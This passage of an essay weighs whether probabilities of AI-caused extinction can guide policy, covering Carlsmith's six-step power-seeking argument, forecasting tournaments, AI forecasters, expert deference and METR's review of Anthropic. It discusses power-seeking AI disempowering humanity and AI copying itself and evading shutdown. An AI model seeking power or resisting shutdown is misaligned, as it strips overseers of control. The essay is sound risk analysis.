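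They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind researchers trying to forecast this one. Their complaint is that nobody can justify any particular number well enough for a government to act on it. (They also argue that a government owes people such a justification before it restricts their freedom, but that is a separate argument.)

### Counting past cases

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the frequency. No single class is correct, since the insurer could choose drivers of the same age, in the same city or with the same car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by around 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

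The choice of past events for comparison matters more when the event being forecast is unusual. In 2015, a forecaster estimating the probability that Greece would leave the euro could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps with the main uncertainties: whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

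Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to make an estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Deadlier attacks are rarer, following a regular curve, and extending that curve to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of three in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths and the extension covers seven more. If the curve bent slightly downwards, the probability could be a thousand times lower, and the slope varied a lot even within the 50 years of data.

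### Why asteroids are different

A similar extrapolation works much better for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often a very large one should occur. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The estimate rests on a count and a physical model, and other scientists can check both.

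Even the asteroid calculation covers only the natural hazard. titotal points out that people might deflect an asteroid, and nobody has data on how likely they are to succeed. With AI, there is no natural hazard to estimate separately, because the whole risk depends on what people build and how they respond to problems. Some researchers have modeled when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI.

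### Carlsmith's six steps

The claim that no usable model exists can be tested on one of the most detailed attempts to build one, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened. In 2023, a group of superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities for the same steps.

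| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
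| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith's calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

By May 2022, his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He had warned that the numbers were unstable. The lowest and highest inputs he found plausible gave results of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

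Carlsmith's calculation doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The asteroid estimate is based mostly on measurements, while his is based on six judgments, and multiplying those judgments together can't make them more reliable.

However, the steps show where people disagree, which a single p(doom) can't. The superforecasters thought each of the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith did. Their figures imply a 42% chance of all three, compared with 21% on his. The main disagreement is over steps 4 and 5, which concern how far a power-seeking AI would get before people stopped it. An official can look for evidence on that, for example in how quickly companies notice and contain systems that misbehave. Step 6 is partly a moral question, so forecasting skill is of limited help.

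Carlsmith also invites readers to replace his inputs with their own. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has settled the first two steps can set both to 100%. If Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, the result rises to about 10%.

### Can multiplying steps mislead?

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the race into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which gave a total chance of 1 in 64, or about 2%. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low. titotal thinks Silver's mistake was probably treating the stages as unrelated, when a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages is also more likely to survive the later ones.

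Carlsmith discusses this problem, which arises when people don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. He adds that people hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each extra step lowers the result. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%. A third problem is that the catastrophe could happen without all six steps, which is why he would have added a percentage point or two to his 5%.

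All three problems make Carlsmith's estimate too low, but dividing survival into steps can make an estimate of the risk too high. Some reviewers of the report argued that survival, rather than disaster, needs many things to go right. If survival needs six safeguards and each has a 90% chance of holding, the risk of disaster is 47%. One reviewer divided the path to disaster into three broader steps with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives a risk of about 77%.

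The superforecasters' answers suggest how large the effect can be. When they estimated the probability of all six steps together, they gave 1%, about five times the product of their estimates for the individual steps. Part of that gap may come from multiplying medians, since the result can differ from the median of each forecaster's own product.

Carlsmith replies that judging the conclusion directly is also risky, because it hides how many conditions the conclusion depends on. He also rewrote the argument in three steps, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent with it. The gap in the superforecasters' answers is more informative, and a forecaster who estimates both ways can at least be asked to explain the difference.

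### How scoring rules work

A forecaster who can't offer a frequency or a model may still have a good track record. Measuring one requires a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The same forecast scores −0.36 or −1.20, and scores closer to zero are better.

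Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25, which is worse, if they report 90%.

A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of accuracy, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Extinction forecasts are even harder to test. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them, and if it doesn't, forecasts of 1% and one in a million will both get nearly perfect scores, although the first is 10,000 times the second.

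The logarithmic score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider plausible, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%, and a policymaker who shared those beliefs should use the same number. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they also argue that the score encourages high estimates. They think someone who is unsure should report the higher end of the plausible range, because a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

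### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor support their argument about track records with a thought experiment in which the true probabilities of the forecast events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions the two forecasters would have to answer for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

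They estimate that detecting a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, and they conclude that nobody could ever do it.

These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Some questions are harder to score well on than others, so the luck of which questions each forecaster gets outweighs F's tiny advantage. But forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G then give identical answers and get identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is at least 1%, so most of the noise cancels when their scores are compared.

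The number of questions needed is roughly 2.7 times the variance of the difference between the two scores on one question, divided by the square of its average. (The 2.7 is 1.645², from the 95% requirement.) Writing e for G's floor of 0.01:

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | e²/4 | e³/3 |
| Variance of the difference | e²/4 | e⁴/3 |
| Questions needed | 2.7 × 4/e² ≈ 108,000 | 2.7 × 3/e² ≈ 81,000 |

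About 10⁵ questions are therefore enough under either scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is a thousand times larger for the logarithmic score and ten million times larger for the Brier score. Among 108,000 questions, about 1,080 would have a true probability below 1%. About five of those events would happen, while G's forecasts imply about eleven, a difference just large enough to detect.

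A test designed for the purpose could be much shorter. About 1,000 questions would be enough if the organizers asked only about events with probabilities below 1%. A larger error would take fewer questions to detect. If someone gave a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, and those forecasts were correct, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event happening, but if the real chance of each were one in a million, almost certainly none would happen.

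It is therefore possible in principle to detect whether forecasters exaggerate small risks, but real track records are far too short. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, few of them designed to detect this. The events in a longer record would also have to be similar enough to an AI catastrophe for forecasting skill to carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe this because of the forecaster's success at predicting elections.

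### What the tournament's forecasters got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant.

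On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
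| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on AI, but they did worse on some other technologies because they expected fast progress there too. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the experts' advantage on AI may come as much from general optimism about technology as from an understanding of AI.

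These results weaken one piece of advice from Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote that anyone who does use the tournament's risk estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research had found trained forecasters more accurate than specialists. The superforecasters showed no such advantage overall, and they did worse on AI progress.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems,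 a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in September. Some experts Alexander mentions doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. The misses are not independent, since one wrong belief about the speed of progress would make many forecasts wrong at once.

Underestimating progress may also have lowered the superforecasters' estimates of risk. The experts on the institute's 2026 panel gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe when they assumed rapid progress. But a forecaster who misjudges when AI will win a mathematics medal could still be right that people would keep control of it.

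Participants' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various long-term risks, so it didn't show whose long-run estimates to trust, as the researchers had hoped it would. With only 38 questions, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, and some of the questions had little to do with AI. An official can't dismiss either the worried or the calm forecasters as the inaccurate ones.

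The early questions could reveal little. Individual forecasters failed to beat two basic formulas on them, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The formulas score well on such questions, and would keep doing so until the year of a catastrophe.

### A defense of giving numbers anyway

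An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities are useful even when nobody can verify them, because the alternative is words, which people interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and the employee asked by how much. That prediction is also a judgment about extinction risk, and it has no better track record than the estimates they reject.

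The reply also argued that forecasts are valuable because they change with the evidence. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The site's combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. During this time, commentators were confidently writing that Russia wouldn't invade. The example is good evidence that people can forecast wars a few months ahead, but it doesn't show that the same people can forecast extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events.

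Another example in the reply is more useful, partly because it contains a mistake. It imagines a skeptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The skeptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers contradict one another. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already contributes

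0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

which is ten times the skeptic's total. At least one of the three numbers has to change. Someone who had only called the risk "negligible" would never have noticed. This kind of check can't show that an estimate is right, but it can expose one that doesn't fit the person's other beliefs, and an official can carry it out without waiting until 2100.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

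Researchers have also tried to create an incentive for accuracy that doesn't depend on the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. One solution they propose is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

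Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. Suppose several teams must each guess the others' answers without communicating. They need an answer that each can expect the others to reach, and if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural choice is the most accurate answer.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a normal scoring rule based on the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

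Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result but doubt that it extends to extinction. The method works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and if aiming for the truth is the easiest way to guess what others will say. If there is little evidence to find, effort doesn't help much. Now that the 2022 tournament has published its medians, a forecaster can start from those. The answers would then converge without becoming more accurate, though the convergence might look like growing knowledge.

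The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, judging participants by how well they predicted one another's views. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. If this skill reflects good judgment in general, the finding is some evidence for the lower estimates. But just over half the participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were low, and people generally find it easier to predict others who think as they do. Reciprocal scoring also can't distinguish a forecaster who is wrong from one who is right before everyone else. One participant later wrote that their group had barely argued and that less work went into the estimates than readers would assume.

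### Forecasts of smaller harms

Forecasts can also cover harms small enough to observe. On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. Four leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard reports the median probability. The models repeat this every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

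For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity before 2031, their first forecasts gave a probability of 0.47%. With the deadline moved to the end of 2050, they gave 6%, three times the human experts' 2%. The four models also disagreed with one another, even though they all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Their individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The smaller harms matter more for testing. AIRO also covers cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions, at several levels of severity. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and the Forecasting Research Institute stresses that economic damage alone can be enough. Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that setting a deadline and waiting, the usual way to test a forecast, doesn't work for the death of everyone, but that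 people can observe smaller losses, which might tell us something about larger ones.

AI models don't get tired, so they could build up a much longer record than human forecasters. But the record will contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. If a model forecasts the same cyber losses every week at five levels of severity, one large attack could decide hundreds of those forecasts at once. Such forecasts aren't independent, unlike the 10⁵ questions in the calculation above.

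It is also unclear how far success at forecasting small harms would carry over to forecasting extinction. titotal expects that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear. An AI forecaster might become excellent at predicting fraud losses and still know little about whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

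The AI forecasters have an impressive record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, one matched the superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, and Alexander reported in November that the best now equal or beat top humans. Two weaknesses matter for policy. The AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, just as human forecasters have. And in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another, than on ordinary ones. A legislator needs conditional forecasts to judge whether a safety rule would reduce the risk.

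Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centers. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, since their record consists mostly of short-term questions on topics such as elections and wars, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time one conflicted with his view.

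AIRO's shortest forecasts cover six months, so the first of them come due in March 2027.

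## When should an official defer to an expert's probability?

Track records are too short to settle which forecaster an official should believe about extinction, and Congress may vote on a bill before they get much longer. The official still has to decide how to use Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%". One option is to defer, which means moving your own probability towards another person's because that person holds it. People routinely defer to doctors and weather forecasters, usually without hearing their reasons. Philosophers have worked out fairly exact conditions for when deference makes sense, and AI risk meets only some of them.

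### Choosing between experts without being one

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when they disagree. A senator listening to Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun is in this position. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the senator could use: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their past records, how many other experts agree with each, and what third parties think of their competence.

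A novice can't easily judge experts' arguments directly, because they depend on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't check. But a novice can see whether each expert answers the other's points. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never answers her rebuttals, she probably knows more, even if the novice can't assess any of them. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have those too. The comparison should be easier for AI risk than for most scientific disputes, because both sides write for general readers and much of the argument is about companies and governments. But Hubinger's post gives a senator little to compare beyond a number and Anthropic's lack of a plan.

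Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who believes whatever a guru believes adds none, however reliable the guru is. Many AI safety researchers have read the same papers and worked in the same few offices, so counting how many are worried overstates the evidence.

Goldman treats credentials as third-party assessments. A university that awards a degree vouches that the holder has mastered the methods its field considers basic. Hinton's Nobel Prize and LeCun's Turing Award are evidence of great achievement in machine learning, but no institution certifies people in forecasting human extinction. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, made this complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the week after Hubinger's post. He wrote that most people who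 hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting such an event.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, the novice should trust the other. This test is less useful for AI, because staff at the same company can have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down.

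Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can judge later. Few people can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A person who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others don't. Extinction forecasts never become checkable in this way, so the official has no such record to use on the main question.

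Some philosophers doubt that experts deserve this much attention. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi draws on psychological studies to argue that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices' and that experts have much the same biases. This is too strong as a general claim, since experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament clearly beat educated members of the public. Mizrahi could still be right about questions as distant as extinction.

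### Better informed, or better at reasoning?

In *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), Ned Hall separated two reasons a person can deserve deference. A database expert has more information than the listener. An analyst expert is better at judging what a given body of information supports, but may lack some of the listener's information.

If a database expert knows everything the official knows and more, and reasons sensibly, the official can adopt the expert's probability as it stands. With an analyst expert, she should adopt the probability the expert would give after learning what she knows. A senator who has had a classified briefing on China's AI program should therefore describe what she learned, as far as secrecy allows, and ask what probability the expert would give if it were true.

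Hubinger probably has an advantage over the official in both information and judgment. He can see results from models that the public hasn't used, and he has spent years studying how AI systems come to pursue the wrong aims. What a hearing should try to learn from him depends on which advantage explains the gap between his estimate and the official's. If it is information, the committee should ask for that information, and his opinion adds little once its own advisers have studied it. If it is judgment, documents won't help, and the committee has to find out how he reasons.

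### Adopting the expert's number

The simplest rule of deference is

P(doom, given that the expert's probability is x) = x

An official who defers outright to an expert adopts the expert's probability, so if she hears 10% she moves to 10%, whatever she believed before. This rule fails if she knows something relevant that the expert doesn't. Someone who can see a storm coming shouldn't accept this morning's forecast of a 20% chance of rain. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga therefore distinguishes between deferring to a person outright and deferring only after allowing for one's own extra information.

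Modest experts, who aren't certain that others should defer to them, cause a harder problem. Hinton sounds like one, since he calls his own estimate a gut feeling. Suppose an official decides to adopt the estimate of whichever of two researchers understands AI better. One of them thinks the risk is 19% if he understands AI better than his rival, and 1% if his rival understands it better. He considers these equally likely, so he says 10%. The official then learns from a reliable source that he does understand AI better. Under her rule she adopts 10%, although he would say 19% if he knew what she knows.

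Elga's 2013 repair is to adopt the probability the expert would have after learning that his opinion is the one to follow, which gives 19% in the example. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues, 2021) argues that repairs of this kind are too weak, because a person can satisfy them while regarding the supposed expert as an anti-expert, someone whose opinions tend to lead away from the truth.

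*Deference Done Better* proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of one's own. It shows that this amounts to always expecting the other person's estimates to be more accurate than one's own. An official who defers to an expert in this way uses the expert's probabilities but keeps her own values.

Deferring to an expert on "any decision" is a demanding standard. An official might use Hubinger's probabilities to decide which alignment research to fund, but not to judge whether a treaty with China would hold. It is probably right to defer to most AI researchers in this way, on some questions but not others.

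An official also has to judge an expert's accuracy before she hears his probability. Suppose she thinks the risk is 1% and already knows that Hubinger will say 10%. If the risk is 1%, as she believes, her forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 and his has 0.018, which is worse, so she will never want to switch. Anyone's current opinion looks best when judged by that same opinion. She should instead ask whether she would have trusted Hubinger's answer whatever it turned out to be. If she quotes his 10% but would have ignored him at 0.1%, she isn't deferring to him.

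### From 1% to 2.9%

An official unwilling to adopt Hubinger's number can still treat his statement of it as evidence. She needs to estimate how many times as likely he would be to say "10%" if doom is coming than if it isn't, and multiply her odds of doom by that ratio. If she starts at 1%, her odds are 1 to 99. A ratio of three makes them 3 to 99, or a probability of about 2.9%.

| How much likelier the statement is if doom is coming | Official's new probability, starting from 1% |
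|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1% |
| 3 times | 2.9% |
| 10 times | 9.2% |
| 11 times | 10% |

The last row shows how much trust the simple rule requires. An official who moves from 1% to the expert's 10% is treating the expert's statement as 11 times more likely if doom is coming than if it isn't.

Nobody has measured the ratio, but an official can reason about it. Suppose she thinks a person in Hubinger's job would say 10% or more with probability 60% if doom were coming and 20% if it weren't. That gives the ratio of three. The same assumptions commit her to lowering her estimate if he says less than 10%, because that answer has probability 40% if doom is coming and 80% if it isn't. Her estimate would then fall from 1% to about 0.5%. If she wouldn't have lowered it in that case, she isn't justified in raising it when he says 10% or more.

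A ratio near three seems easier to defend than one near ten. Hinton was already giving 10% to 20% in 2023, when AI systems were far weaker, so experts make such statements fairly often whatever the latest evidence shows. Selection makes the statements even weaker evidence. Thousands of people work at AI companies, and Hubinger's post reached Congress because it was alarming. If some senior researcher would have posted something similar whatever the evidence showed, the fact that one did is hardly evidence. A committee can avoid this problem by choosing its witnesses before it knows their estimates, for example by calling the head of alignment research at every large developer.

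The method can also give the official a higher probability than the expert's. If she starts at 5% and uses the same ratio of three, she ends at 13.6%, well above Hubinger's lower bound. That could be reasonable if her 5% is based on evidence he hasn't seen, but if they have both read the same articles, she has counted those articles twice.

### What AI researchers are expert in

The ratio should also depend on whether the question falls within the expert's field, and a probability of extinction covers several fields. Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument makes them easy to separate. AI researchers are the natural people to ask whether anyone can build AI that outperforms the best humans, and alignment researchers know most about how hard it is to stop such systems from seeking power. Economists may know as much as these researchers about the incentives to build them. How far a power-seeking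 AI would get before people stopped it depends on computer security, armies, public health agencies and governments, and an AI researcher may know little about any of these.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about that later part of the argument, where AI researchers' training helps least. An official who defers to AI researchers on the whole argument therefore defers to them on that part too.

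An official can defer on part of the chain instead. Imagine a researcher who sees a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within a decade, a 40% chance that it then seeks power in ways nobody intended, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

The official might accept the first two figures and replace the third, the chance that nobody stops it. If she has good reason to think governments would react quickly and puts that chance at 20%, the total falls to 4%. But a senator who has watched Congress plan its last four working days before an election might expect a slow response and put it at 90%, which gives 18%. Knowing more about institutions than Hubinger does is not in itself a reason to give a lower probability than his.

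Lab staff do know their own companies well. Much of the risk depends on whether managers would delay a profitable model after a worrying test result, and staff have seen how their managers behave. They have also seen models and data that the public hasn't.

### Checking what insiders have seen

An official can't inspect that evidence herself, but an independent evaluator can do it for her. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic admits outside evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic lets the evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions, and asks that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially.

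METR, the research institute that also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under one such arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

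They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark data gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and only 1.4 times when they included other developers' models. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Much of this uncertainty is lost when others report the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized it as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and didn't give a range or mention well-specified tasks.

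The finding bears on Hubinger's number because recursive self-improvement was his main worry. In September an outsider mostly had to rely on the companies' claims that AI was speeding up AI research, but by November METR had looked at the internal data and agreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also supports his view that the risk from present models is low, since it agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. None of this tests the 10% itself, since research moving twice as fast is compatible with a risk of 1% or 60%.

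Readers of the assessment can't check METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the acceleration. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

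An official who relies on the assessment has therefore moved her trust from Anthropic to METR, and should ask Goldman's questions about METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's warning that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. These answers are fairly good, but the amount of control Anthropic kept is a real weakness.

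The benefit of access is clearest where Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was accurate, but an outsider would not have guessed from it how close the company was to doubling its research speed.

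Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". So a redacted document can still support a firm conclusion, although readers can't tell how the hidden evidence would change it.

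The result also counts slightly in the insiders' favor, because on this question they knew something that well-informed outsiders didn't. People inside the companies had been saying for some time that research was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

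Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Goldman's novice has only what the experts choose to reveal, but a legislative committee can demand documents and hear witnesses in private. The fear of helping competitors is a much weaker reason to withhold evidence from a closed session than from the public.

Even full access would help only partly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to take control. An evaluator can compare a claimed speed-up with records of past progress, but has no similar records for a claimed 10% chance of extinction.

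### Eight weeks of argument

If private evidence explained most of the disagreement about AI risk, sharing it would narrow the disagreement. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a related idea, that people disagree because they haven't properly engaged with the other side's arguments. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

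The institute recruited 22 people. The 11 in the concerned group were all experts on AI or existential risk, and the 11 skeptics were mostly superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and discussed them online. Both groups estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

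| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's odds started at about 330 times the skeptics' and ended at about 210 times. The gap narrowed somewhat, but the two groups still disagreed widely after two months of effort.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

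The groups mostly agreed about the next few years, so short-term expectations explained little of their disagreement. Both thought it very likely that AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work would exist by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The skeptics expected slower change and thought that killing everyone would be very hard, while the concerned group expected powerful systems to pursue goals of their own. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

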